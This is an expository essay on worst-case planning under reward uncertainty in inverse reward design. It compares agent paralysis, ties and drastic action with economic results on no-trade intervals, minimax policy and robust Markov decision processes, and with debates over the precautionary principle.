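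Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose the initial state as one possible reference point. If the initial state's features are all zero, the robot stays in place, or tries to, when its estimates of the reward vary widely. They describe this as desirable, so some paralysis is intended. If the reference point is instead the average feature totals from training, a robot that rejects everything unfamiliar tries to reproduce those totals and may keep moving.

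### The no-trade interval

Economists have studied the same kind of paralysis in investors. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, examined an investor who can't settle on a single set of probabilities. Such an investor may neither buy nor sell an asset over a range of prices, whereas standard expected utility theory predicts only one such price. Their 1988 working paper, *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, also reports that the range widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty.

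Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, give an example that they credit to Mukerji and Tallon. An asset pays 1 in a bad state and 3 in a good one, and the investor knows only that the good state's probability is between 0.4 and 0.7. The asset's lowest expected payoff is $1 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.8$, and the investor buys only below that price. A short seller, who sells the asset now and owes its payoff later, loses most in the good state, so the investor sells short only above the highest expected payoff, $1 + 2 \times 0.7 = 2.4$. At prices between 1.8 and 2.4, the investor does nothing.

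At a price of 2.0, for example, buying loses 0.2 in the worst case and selling short loses 0.4. If the good state had a probability of 0.5, both trades would break even on average, so the investor would have no reason to make either. That probability lies inside the investor's range, so the mixture condition applies. At a price of 1.7, the break-even probability is 0.35, which lies outside the range, and the investor buys.

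In *Who would invest only in the risk-free asset?*, Azevedo, Pinheiro and colleagues (2016) prove a much more general version of this result for continuous trading in several assets. Under some technical conditions, a worst-case investor keeps everything in the riskless asset if and only if no portfolio has an expected gain under at least one of the investor's probability models. Their proof also swaps the maximum and the minimum. *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity* (2014) notes that the worst-case model is often one in which the risky asset's expected return equals the interest rate, and an ordinary investor who believed that model would not hold the asset either.

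The parallel with Azevedo and colleagues' theorem is imperfect. The theorem's set of models is convex, so any mixture of the investor's models is also one the investor considers possible, whereas a mixture of reward functions need not be a hypothesis that anyone holds. An agent with only $v$ and $-v$ in its set is certain that something matters, but the equal mixture of the two, under which nothing matters, still paralyzes it.

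Timing can remove the no-trade interval. Greinecker and Kuzmics consider an asset that will be worth either −1 or +1. If the probability of +1 could be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, a risk-neutral worst-case investor who sees the price first refuses to trade at any price between −0.5 and +0.5. In a simplified version of their example, the price is equally likely to be −0.25 or +0.25 and is unrelated to the asset's final value. Before seeing the price, the investor places an order to buy one unit if it is low and sell one short if it is high.

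| Final value | Profit if the price is −0.25 (buy) | Profit if the price is +0.25 (sell) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | −0.75 | +1.25 | +0.25 |

The order earns 0.25 on average whatever the asset turns out to be worth, so it beats never trading. The price supplies the randomness, as the coin does in Raiffa's argument. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that, when orders of this kind are available, any choice a cautious investor makes is one that an expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk could also have made. Their result holds for many kinds of cautious investor and includes cases in which prices do carry information about the final value.

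Similarly, a worst-case agent that commits to a whole policy in advance may act where one that reapplies the worst-case rule in each new situation would do nothing. But this works only if the situations offset each other, so that under the same hypothesis, acting loses reward in one and gains it in another. Repeated crossings of the same novel feature don't meet this condition.

The inertia also depends on the investor's starting position. According to *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022), it vanishes if the investor already carries a risk that the asset can't hedge. Holding nothing is attractive because it is certain, and an investor with such a risk has no certain position to protect. The equivalent for an agent is a fallback whose value differs between hypotheses. Suppose the fallback scores 0 under one hypothesis and −10 under another. A small plan that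 lowers the score by 1 under the first and raises it by 1 under the second would improve the minimum from −10 to −9, so the agent takes it. If the fallback scored 0 under both, the same plan would have a minimum of −1 and the agent would refuse it.

### Freezing, ties and drastic action

A worst-case agent can therefore fail in ways that look very different to an observer. The table gives an invented example of each, with scores under two hypotheses.

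| Outcome | Acting | Fallback | Lowest if it acts | Lowest if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | +8, −2 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 | Fallback |
| Tie | +8, −50 | 0, −50 | −50 | −50 | Undetermined |
| Drastic action | −60, −40 | 0, −100 | −60 | −100 | Act |

Freezing is paralysis in the strict sense, where the fallback's minimum is higher than any other.

In a tie, every option has the same lowest value and the criterion gives no guidance. This can happen when every option is equally terrible under one hypothesis, or when rewards have a minimum and every plan receives it under some hypothesis. The agent's behaviour then depends on an implementation detail, such as which option the planner lists first. It may stand still and look frozen, or it may drive across the lava. In the table, acting is never worse than the fallback and is better under the first hypothesis, yet maximin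 ranks the two equally. Comparing the next-lowest scores would break the tie in favour of acting, and so would Taylor's extra term if $u$ favoured it.

A worst-case agent takes drastic action when the fallback itself scores badly. Suppose a gardening robot finds an unfamiliar weed. If it does nothing, the weed spreads, and the robot loses nothing under the first hypothesis and 100 under the second. If it digs up the whole garden, it loses 60 under the first hypothesis and 40 under the second. A robot that minimizes its worst-case loss digs up the garden, because it then loses at most 60 instead of 100, even if it considers the second hypothesis extremely improbable.

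Setting the fallback to zero under every hypothesis reverses this choice. Digging up the garden now scores −60 under the first hypothesis and +60 under the second, so the robot leaves the weed alone, even if the second hypothesis is almost certainly right. The tie in the table remains, because acting now scores +8 and 0 while the fallback scores 0 and 0. Setting the fallback to zero therefore protects the garden from the robot by ignoring whatever the weed does while the robot does nothing, which is reasonable only if inaction is fairly harmless.

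## How do wide hypothesis spaces and extreme samples increase caution?

A worst-case agent's behaviour depends heavily on which hypotheses are in the set, because one improbable hypothesis can be enough to rule out a plan. Designers influence which hypotheses are included through the width of the prior and the number of samples the planner draws from the posterior. Either of these seemingly technical choices can determine whether the agent acts.

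### Adding hypotheses

Let $W$ be a set of reward hypotheses, and let $W'$ contain all of them and some others. For any plan $\xi$,

$$\min_{w \in W'} w^\top \phi(\xi) \;\le\; \min_{w \in W} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Adding hypotheses either lowers a plan's minimum reward or leaves it unchanged. If the fallback scores zero under every hypothesis, its minimum stays at zero, so adding more hypotheses can reduce the number of plans that beat it but never increase it.

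A wider hypothesis space can make an agent less cautious if the value of the safe alternative also varies. Suppose an agent refuses a shortcut with a worst case of −14 because the known route is worth 10. Its designers then add a hypothesis under which the known route is worth −20 and the shortcut is worth 0. The worst case is now −20 for the known route and still −14 for the shortcut, so the agent takes the shortcut. A wider space reliably makes an agent more cautious only when the agent has a fallback whose value is certain.

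Adding a hypothesis can lower the reward an agent can guarantee, even if the hypothesis isn't extreme. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions, knowing that one pays 1 each time and the other pays nothing, but not which is which. If it can't see its rewards, its best plan is to toss a coin each time, which guarantees an expected total of 5 when future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9. If it can see them, it learns which action pays after one try, and the guarantee rises to 9.5. Adding a moderate hypothesis, under which both actions pay 0.5, lowers that guarantee to 5, because every plan earns 5 if the hypothesis is true. Tossing a coin each time then guarantees as much as any other plan. An agent using inverse reward design never observes the intended reward, so the added hypothesis wouldn't lower its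 guarantee unless it could ask someone about the reward.

A more basic problem is that a Gaussian prior rules out no penalty, however large, so a plan that crosses lava has no finite worst case. Familiar features such as grass and dirt can cause the same problem, because training makes extreme weights on them improbable but not impossible. For any plan whose feature totals differ from those of the reference point, some list of weights gives the plan a negative score, and multiplying those weights by a million makes the score a million times worse. An agent that took the minimum over the whole space would therefore always choose the fallback.

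The designer can avoid this by cutting the prior off at some minimum weight. The shortcut is worth $16 + w$ and the known route is worth 10. If the designer excludes weights below −5, the shortcut's worst case is 11 and the agent takes it. If she excludes only weights below −9, the worst case is 7 and the agent refuses. Unless she has some reason to think that −9 is possible, the agent's choice depends only on where she put the cut-off. Sampling also produces a finite worst case, but the limit it sets is harder to see.

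### The number of samples

Suppose the agent's beliefs about $w$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The agent draws $N$ samples and refuses the shortcut if the lowest is below −6, which is two standard deviations below the mean.

| Samples | Expected lowest draw, in standard deviations | Expected lowest $w$ | Shortcut's worst case | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
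| 10 | −1.54 | −4.6 | 11.4 | 21% |
| 100 | −2.51 | −7.5 | 8.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | −9.7 | 6.3 | over 99.9% |

The agent typically takes the shortcut with 10 samples and refuses it with 100, even though its beliefs are the same. With 30 samples, it is about equally likely to do either, so its choice could change from one run to the next.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use a formula that makes the hidden setting explicit. If $N$ values come from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their expected minimum is approximately

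$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Taking the minimum is therefore much like subtracting a penalty from the mean. The number of samples sets the multiplier and the prior sets $\sigma$. The multiplier grows slowly: going from 10 samples to 1,000 roughly doubles it, which is also what doubling the prior's standard deviation would do to the penalty. With fatter tails, the sample size matters much more. Under a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are far more common than a Gaussian's, ten times as many samples make the typical lowest draw about ten times as extreme.

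Caution depends just as strongly on sample size when the danger is a single rare hypothesis. In the original shortcut example, $w$ was −30 with probability 0.01 and +30 otherwise. A sample of 10 has about a 10% chance of including the bad hypothesis, and a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes 299 samples. The agent with 10 samples will probably cross a cell it should have avoided if the intended weight is −30. The agent with 299 samples will probably give up 36 points unnecessarily if the intended weight is +30.

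The sample size can also be read as a percentile. On average, the lowest of $N$ samples falls at the $1/(N+1)$ quantile of the posterior, which is about 9% for 10 samples and 1% for 100. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) lets the designer control this percentile directly. Its agent is unsure how the world responds to actions, not what the rewards are, and it uses the $k$th-lowest value among $N$ sampled models. This puts the most weight on models near the $(k-1)/(N-1)$ quantile, which is about 11% for the second-lowest of 10 and 1% for the second-lowest of 100. Raising $N$ without raising $k$ therefore makes the agent more pessimistic.

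Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, study a method that takes a weighted average over the $k$ lowest of $N$ sampled models. They prove that the expected value of a policy never rises as $N$ grows with $k$ fixed, and never falls as $k$ grows with $N$ fixed. Averaging over a fixed share of the posterior, instead of a fixed number of samples, would stop the estimate from drifting downwards as $N$ grows.

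More pessimism can improve performance. An and colleagues studied offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. They trained $N$ neural networks to predict the value of each action and had the agent use the lowest prediction. On a simulated running task, raising $N$ penalised random actions more heavily relative to actions from the dataset. It also improved the agent's actual performance enough to beat the previous best method by a large margin. But the uncertainty in these experiments came from prediction errors. A policy that maximises predicted value favours actions whose value the networks overestimate, so lowering doubtful predictions corrects a known bias. There is no comparable reason to think that an agent's beliefs about unfamiliar terrain are too optimistic.

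An and colleagues sometimes needed as many as 500 networks, and they traced this to the networks being too alike. If all the networks respond in nearly the same way as an action changes in some direction, their predictions barely differ, and the agent can move away from the data in that direction without much penalty. Training the networks to differ cut the number needed to as little as a tenth. Samples from a posterior can also be too alike, and a hundred near-identical samples provide little more caution than one.

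The number of options available to the planner also matters. In the table, an agent with 100 samples refuses a shortcut 90% of the time. If it can choose from fifty shortcuts, each across a different novel feature, the chance that it accepts at least one is over 99%. Under the agent's beliefs, that shortcut is no safer than the others. The agent accepts it because none of its samples happened to give that feature a very negative weight.

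### One worst case per plan or one per step

The choice between one minimum for the whole trajectory and one at each time step also affects how cautious the inverse reward design planner is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the per-step version as

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

A sum of minimums can't be higher than the minimum of the sum, so the per-step version is at least as pessimistic about every plan. If lava is the only feature the agent is unsure of, the two versions agree, because the same hypothesis is worst at every lava cell. They differ when the route also crosses ice and different hypotheses are worst for lava and for ice.

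The gap widens with the number of novel features. Suppose a route crosses several novel terrains once each, and the agent's beliefs about their weights are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, as before. With 100 samples, the expected worst-case contributions are as follows.

| Novel terrains crossed | Minimum at each step | Minimum over the whole route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
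| 4 | −30.1 | −15.0 |
| 10 | −75.2 | −23.8 |

The per-step penalty grows in proportion to the number of terrains, while the whole-route penalty grows with the square root of that number because good and bad weights partly cancel within each sample. With ten new terrains, the whole-route planner guards against a total below −23.8, which has about a 0.6% chance under the agent's own beliefs. The per-step planner guards against a total below −75.2, which those beliefs make practically impossible, with a chance of roughly one in $10^{15}$.

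A similar choice arises in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent can be pessimistic at every update of its value estimates or only once, at the end. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) reviews the field and finds that most methods do it at every update. If an estimate sums 25 steps, each with an independent error of standard deviation 1, subtracting one standard deviation at every step lowers the estimate by 25, while subtracting one standard deviation of the total lowers it by 5.

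Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the per-step version substantially more robust. When they compared planning methods before running the Lavaland experiment, the choice between the two minimums made the biggest difference. They suggest this is because the planner had only a limited number of samples from an approximate posterior. The per-step version can use a different sample to capture the worst case for each terrain type, while the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain type at once.

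A sample that is negative on every novel feature quickly becomes rare as the number of features grows. With ten novel features, each equally likely to be good or bad, a random sample is negative on all ten about once in 1,024 draws, so a set of 100 samples has only a 9% chance of including one.

A planner that can choose how much of each novel terrain to cross can also find a mixture that scores well under every sample in a small set. The agent then crosses unfamiliar ground that it wrongly treats as safe. Suppose there are $d$ novel terrains with independent weights distributed symmetrically around zero. By a standard counting argument in geometry, the chance that some mixture scores above zero under all $N$ samples equals the chance of getting at most $d - 1$ heads in $N + d - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. With ten terrains, that is 50% for 10 samples and 3% for 20. A per-step planner makes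 this mistake only if some terrain has a positive weight in every sample, which has about a 1% chance with ten terrains and 10 samples.

The calculation supports Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' explanation, but their comparison doesn't settle it. Their measure, like the lava count in the main experiment, doesn't penalise needless refusals.

### Rectangular and coupled reward sets

Research on robust Markov decision processes treats the same choice more formally. In these models, the agent knows only that the rewards, the effects of its actions, or both lie in some uncertainty set, and it looks for the policy with the best worst case over that set. The set is rectangular if it is built from a separate set for each state, so each state's reward can be at its worst regardless of the others. The set is coupled if the reward in one state limits the possible rewards in other states.

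For example, suppose the weights on lava and ice could each be anywhere from −6 to +6. If every combination is possible, the set of weights is a square, and a route that crosses both terrains once can lose 12. If the pair must instead lie within a circle of radius 6, lava can still be −6, but only if ice is 0, and the route can lose at most about 8.5. If the route is worth 10 before counting either terrain and the fallback is worth 0, the agent refuses the route under the square but takes it under the circle.

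The usual way to solve a robust problem is to take the worst reward in each state separately. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove that when the set of possible rewards is coupled across states, this method instead solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains it, like replacing a circle with the square around it. They warn that the rectangular set can be much larger than the real one when there are many states.

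They also work out the penalty exactly when the coupled set is a ball of radius $\alpha$ around a known reward function. Let $d^\pi$ list how often policy $\pi$ visits each state and takes each action there. For an ordinary Euclidean ball, the worst-case return is

$$\rho_{\text{worst}} = \rho_{\text{known}} - \alpha \lVert d^\pi \rVert_2$$

where the last term is $\alpha$ times the square root of the sum of the squared visits. If $\alpha$ is 2 and the agent visits nine different cells once each, it loses at most 6. A rectangular set with the same radius in every state would take away 2 in each cell, or 18 in all. If the agent visits one cell nine times, it loses up to 18 in both cases. A coupled set of this kind therefore encourages the agent to spread its visits over many states. That would be a mistake if all nine cells were lava, since they share one weight and are good or bad together.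 The coupling has to match the way the real uncertainty is linked.

Gadot and colleagues tested the difference on a small problem. They trained one policy against a rectangular set and another against a coupled set, then evaluated both on 1,000 reward functions drawn from a distribution that was not used in training, in which the rewards of different states were correlated. The coupled policy had the better average return over its worst 5% of draws, and its results depended less on the choice of radius. The rectangular set therefore sacrificed ordinary performance and also gave worse results in the bad cases it was supposed to guard against.

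This seems to contradict the Lavaland result, where the per-step planner was more robust. The results probably differ because Gadot and colleagues calculated the worst case exactly over a continuous set, whereas the Lavaland planner searched a limited sample. Treating each terrain separately can make up for hypotheses missing from the sample, but a planner with the full set isn't missing any.

Researchers often assume rectangular sets to make the computation manageable. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that finding the best policy for a general uncertainty set is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. But that result covers sets in which the effects of actions are uncertain as well. When only the rewards are uncertain, Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is unnecessary, because a policy's return is linear in the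 reward function. With a finite list of $K$ reward functions $r_i$, the best policy comes from a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently:

$$\max\, t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $t$ is the return it guarantees. A planner with a hundred sampled rewards and a small, known map can therefore minimise over the whole plan fairly easily, and the main difficulty is knowing whether a hundred samples are enough.

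One drawback of coupling is that the best action in a state can depend on where the agent might have started. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent that starts in the second of two states should always take the safe action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take the safe action in the second state only half the time. This is because the reward function that makes the risky action bad also makes the first state good, so the two possible starts offset each other. If the agent then found itself in the second state and planned again from there, it would switch to always taking the safe action.

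The shape of the set also determines whether irrelevant features affect a decision. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that taking an ensemble's lowest value for each action separately is equivalent to planning for the worst case in a box-shaped set. The box includes a corner where every action has its lowest value at once, even if no network in the ensemble predicts that combination. They consider two tighter shapes: the set of all mixtures of the networks' predictions, and an ellipsoid that fits the predictions' average and correlations and covers a chosen share of them. In their tests, the new approach was more robust than the ensemble methods.

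An ellipsoid, however, must extend further as the number of uncertain features grows. To cover 95% of a Gaussian posterior, it must extend 1.96 standard deviations from the mean with one feature and 4.28 with ten independent features. The same is true of a credible set, which for a Gaussian is an ellipsoid. With a standard deviation of 3, the shortcut's worst case is 10.1 if its one novel feature is the only uncertain one, so the agent takes it. If the agent is also unsure about nine features that have nothing to do with the shortcut, the worst case falls to 3.2 and the agent refuses. Random samples avoid this problem, because the shortcut's lowest reward across 100 draws of $w$ has the same distribution however many other features there are.

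### A space that omits the intended reward

A designer could respond by narrowing the hypothesis space, but that can remove the protection the criterion was meant to provide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They point out that the hypothesis space would probably contain no such approximation if Lavaland's terrains were encoded as colours.

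Suppose the target is yellow, lava is red and grass is green. Screens make yellow by adding red and green light, so if the reward is a linear function of the colour values, the reward for the target must equal the reward for lava plus the reward for grass. If training has established that the target is worth +10 and grass is worth −2, every hypothesis that fits the training data gives lava a value of +12. The robot would drive into the lava even if it planned for the worst case, because none of these hypotheses gives lava a lower value.

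Lin and colleagues' guarantee similarly depends on the ensemble including the true model or one close to it. Their method should give a pessimistic estimate of a policy's return, but their bound on how far the estimate can exceed the true return grows with the probability that the true model is missing and with how different it is from the models included. They argue that this condition is easy to meet in practice if the data cover the environment well and the designer starts with a large pool of models. But the data don't cover novel features, and a larger pool helps only if some of its models can represent them.

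A hypothesis space can also be too wide in some respects and too narrow in others. A Gaussian prior over terrain weights includes the hypothesis that one cell of lava subtracts 5 million points. But if the only features are terrains, no hypothesis can capture a designer's wish that the robot stay out of the garden at night. Doubling the prior's standard deviation would double the worst-case penalty for lava without making the robot any more careful at night. The designer could fix the omission by adding night-time as a feature, but if all the training took place by day, night-time would be a novel feature too. With 100 samples and a standard deviation of 3, a per-step planner would then subtract about 7.5 points for every step the robot took at night, even on an ordinary dirt path.

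## Is doing nothing a safe fallback?

Doing nothing has won many of the comparisons so far because the modeller chose to score it zero under every reward hypothesis. The agent is then certain what doing nothing is worth but unsure what its other actions are worth, so a worst-case rule tends to favour doing nothing. This protects people only if doing nothing is harmless.

### When inaction gives the best guarantee

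A result from economics shows how strong the lean can be. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, study a policy-maker who adjusts $k$ instruments, such as interest rates, to bring $m$ outcomes, such as unemployment and inflation, closer to their targets. The list $y$ gives each outcome's distance from its target if she leaves policy alone, $a$ gives the size of each adjustment, and the matrix $\theta$ gives the effect of each instrument on each outcome. She knows $y$ but has only noisy estimates of $\theta$. Her loss is the sum of the squared gaps that remain, possibly with weights:

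$$L(\theta, a) = \lVert y - \theta a \rVert^2$$

This policy-maker is uncertain only about the effects of her actions, whereas an agent with an uncertain reward is uncertain only about their value. The algebra is still similar, because her unknown $\theta$ multiplies the adjustment just as the agent's unknown $w$ multiplies the feature totals. If she adjusts nothing, $\theta$ drops out and the loss is $\lVert y \rVert^2$, whatever the true effects are.

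Suppose unemployment and inflation are both one point too high, so doing nothing costs $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. One possibility is that raising interest rates lowers inflation by exactly as much as it raises unemployment. A rate rise that shifts each by $t$ points then costs

$$(1 - t)^2 + (1 + t)^2 = 2 + 2t^2$$

A shift of half a point gives a loss of 2.5. Under this hypothesis she can't do better than by doing nothing, and she does worse if a misleading estimate persuades her to act. As long as she can't exclude the hypothesis, no decision rule guarantees an expected loss below 2, and doing nothing guarantees exactly 2. This is the mixture condition for freezing, with all the weight on one hypothesis.

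Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that with more than one target, doing nothing is uniquely minimax-optimal, meaning that every other rule has a higher worst-case expected loss. The conditions are mild. The noise must be able to produce any estimate under any hypothesis, and the policy-maker must be unable to rule out small effects in any direction. Their appendix weakens the second condition for a policy-maker with a single instrument. She only has to consider one hypothesis in which the instrument has an effect and that effect is misaligned, like the rate rise above. She will then ignore her data, however precise the estimates are.

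With one target, the only hypothesis under which acting can't help is that the instrument has no effect, and in that case acting can't do harm either. Doing nothing therefore ties with some rules that use the data. But if the estimate might be biased, even by an arbitrarily small amount, doing nothing is again the only minimax-optimal rule.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) gives a more general condition under which a worst-case agent that chooses its decision rule in advance can ignore evidence. The condition is that, for any probability distribution the agent considers possible for the quantity it cares about, it also considers it possible that this distribution is right and the evidence is unrelated to the quantity. Some minimax-optimal rule then ignores the evidence. In inverse reward design with independent priors, the proxy reward actually is unrelated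 to the value of lava, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the proxy when judging lava.

Doing nothing can be the unique optimum and still win by very little. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend a different rule, which shrinks each adjustment according to the noise in the estimates. In the example, with estimated effects $X_1$ and $X_2$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the rule is

$$a = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{X_1^2 + X_2^2 + 2\sigma^2}$$

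If both estimates are 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the policy-maker adjusts by 0.8, whereas someone who trusted the estimates completely would adjust by 1. If the estimates are right, her loss falls from 2 to 0.08. In the worst case, her expected loss is about 2.17, which is 8.7% higher than if she did nothing. Across all problems with one instrument and Gaussian noise, the largest calculated excess for this rule is 10.4%, and there is a proof that it can't be above 16.9%. In this example, doing nothing avoids an extra expected loss of at most 0.17 but gives up a possible gain of 1.92, so it is the worse choice unless the bad case is very likely.

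The paper is new, and Montiel Olea and colleagues say they produced the proofs and code in close collaboration with generative AI, but the central argument is short enough to check by hand.

### Regret can recommend inaction too

Minimax regret compares each plan with the best alternative under each hypothesis, and with this criterion the agent took the shortcut that it refused under maximin. Minimax regret also favours action in an example by Sven Ove Hansson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A lake seems to be dying, and officials can add iron acetate or do nothing. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake. It would certainly harm land animals that drink the water, but this is less serious than the death of the lake.

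| Choice | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, while minimax regret selects the treatment. Doing nothing might let the lake die, but maximin selects it because the worst outcome of the treatment is worse, with the animals harmed and the lake dying anyway.

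Switching to regret doesn't always make an agent act. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that with at least two targets and two instruments, doing nothing is also the only minimax-regret-optimal rule. Suppose unemployment and inflation are again both one point too high. Each unit of the first instrument lowers one by a point and raises the other by a point, while each unit of the second lowers both by 0.001 points. Someone who knew these effects would leave the first instrument alone and move the second by 1,000 units, bringing the loss to zero. The regret of any policy therefore equals its loss, which is 2 for doing nothing.

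The policy-maker can't reliably get the loss below 2, because the estimates are too noisy to tell an effect of 0.001 from one of −0.001. If the effect went the other way, moving the second instrument by 1,000 units would double both gaps and raise the loss to 8. With smaller moves, the second instrument does almost nothing and the first only adds to the loss.

Rewards can produce the same result. Suppose an agent could add or remove one unit of a novel feature whose weight is either +10 or −10. Doing nothing falls 10 short of the best option in both cases. Adding the unit when the weight is −10, or removing it when the weight is +10, falls 20 short. Minimax regret therefore favours doing nothing over either change, and tossing a coin between the two changes does only as well as doing nothing. The agent in the shortcut example had no opposite action, which is one reason regret favoured the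 shortcut.

### Four meanings of doing nothing

Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that in economic applications, doing nothing usually means leaving policy instruments at their current settings, not setting them to zero. For example, a government that does nothing about a tax keeps the tax. In their application to monetary policy, a central bank that does nothing follows the policy that forecasters already expect.

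This lets the policy-maker use her forecasts for the current policy to work out what inaction is worth. If "zero" meant abolishing the tax, she would need to know how people respond to tax changes to predict the effect of inaction, and she doesn't know that. The forecasts needn't be perfect. A forecast error that is unrelated to her estimates of $\theta$ adds the same amount to the expected loss of every option, so their ranking doesn't change. If the error is related to those estimates, the results may not hold.

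A machine has at least four ways to do nothing. The table compares them for a self-driving car in moving traffic and a pump that gives a patient a blood-pressure drug.

| Meaning | Car | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Null action: send no new command | Coasts without steering | Keeps the last dose rate, whatever happens to the patient |
| Shutdown | Stops in its lane | Stops giving the drug |
| Staying in the current state | Holds its lane and speed, which takes steering | Holds the patient's blood pressure steady, which takes changes of dose |
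| Continuing the previous policy | Drives on along its route, braking as usual | Follows the usual dosing rule |

In a gridworld such as Lavaland, the first three fallbacks are equivalent because nothing moves unless the robot does, so a gridworld is a poor test of whether a fallback is safe. Jessica Taylor's reduced-impact agent uses shutdown as its reference point, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest the initial state. For a car on a motorway, shutdown could mean stopping in the lane, and returning to the initial state could mean driving back to where it started.

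Setting the fallback's value to zero still accounts for a harm that is included in every hypothesis. Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar strip of material across the road. Every hypothesis assigns a reward of −20 to stopping in the lane and between −15 and 0 to driving over the strip. Driving on scores at least +5 relative to stopping, so the car continues. Problems arise when the hypotheses differ about stopping. If one of them leaves out the effect on other road users, it might assign 0 to stopping and −5 to driving over the strip. Driving on then scores −5 under that hypothesis, and the car stops in traffic, however improbable the hypothesis is.

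A designer can also accidentally make stopping look harmless. If the planner counts rewards only until the car shuts down, a collision behind the stationary car a minute later doesn't affect the score. Taylor's agent avoids this mistake by estimating how the world would continue without it, but this works only if the estimate is good.

A fallback that was safe when the agent began may also become dangerous because of what the agent has done since. For example, a patient may tolerate never starting a treatment but not stopping it halfway. A designer therefore has to check the fallback in every state where the agent might need it, or have the agent avoid states where it can't stop safely.

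### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have had a similar argument about the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against possible harms before anyone has proved them. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle but rejects a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic costs are high. He objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Regulating, not regulating and everything in between all create risks, so the principle rules out every option.

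Maximin never rules out every option, because it ranks them and at least one always has the highest minimum. But a rule that accepts a plan only if no hypothesis gives it a negative score can rule out every option. An agent with such a rule can still do nothing only because its designers exempted doing nothing from the test. If they scored it on the same scale as everything else, it would often fail too.

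Sunstein also explains why the strong principle seems to give guidance when, in his view, it gives none. People notice only some of the risks. They mind a loss from the status quo more than an equal benefit forgone, tend to think nature is benign, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Designers can build the same mistakes into an agent. Setting the status quo at zero reward and judging each action by its minimum reward makes the agent extremely averse to losses from the status quo, and leaving other road users out of the features makes stopping look harmless.

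According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's objection assumes that any risk triggers the precautionary principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are typically balanced. But most formulations refer to severe dangers, and historical case studies suggest that the risks are usually unequal. This reply is a good defence of regulators but a weaker one for an agent with a wide, symmetric prior. The agent's planner rejects any plan with a penalty below zero, and under its prior, before any evidence, adding a novel feature is exactly as likely to be harmful as removing it.

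Precaution can also count against inaction. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The World Charter for Nature of 1982 says that activities should not go ahead if their possible harms aren't fully understood. If a factory may be polluting a river, the Charter's principle is a reason for the factory to stop, while Rio's is a reason for the regulator to act, since doing nothing would let any pollution continue.

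The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in a 1975 critique of John Rawls. In his example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago to take it. Since the plane might crash, maximin favors the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi objected that this ignores the probabilities, but the example also depends on New York being safe. If a street accident there could be just as fatal, both jobs have the same worst case and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

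Harsanyi's objection is stronger for the fallback than for a novel feature, where the agent has no evidence for the probabilities. Engineers can find out how often a car that stops in a motorway lane gets hit, so an agent has little reason to treat that outcome as either impossible or certain.

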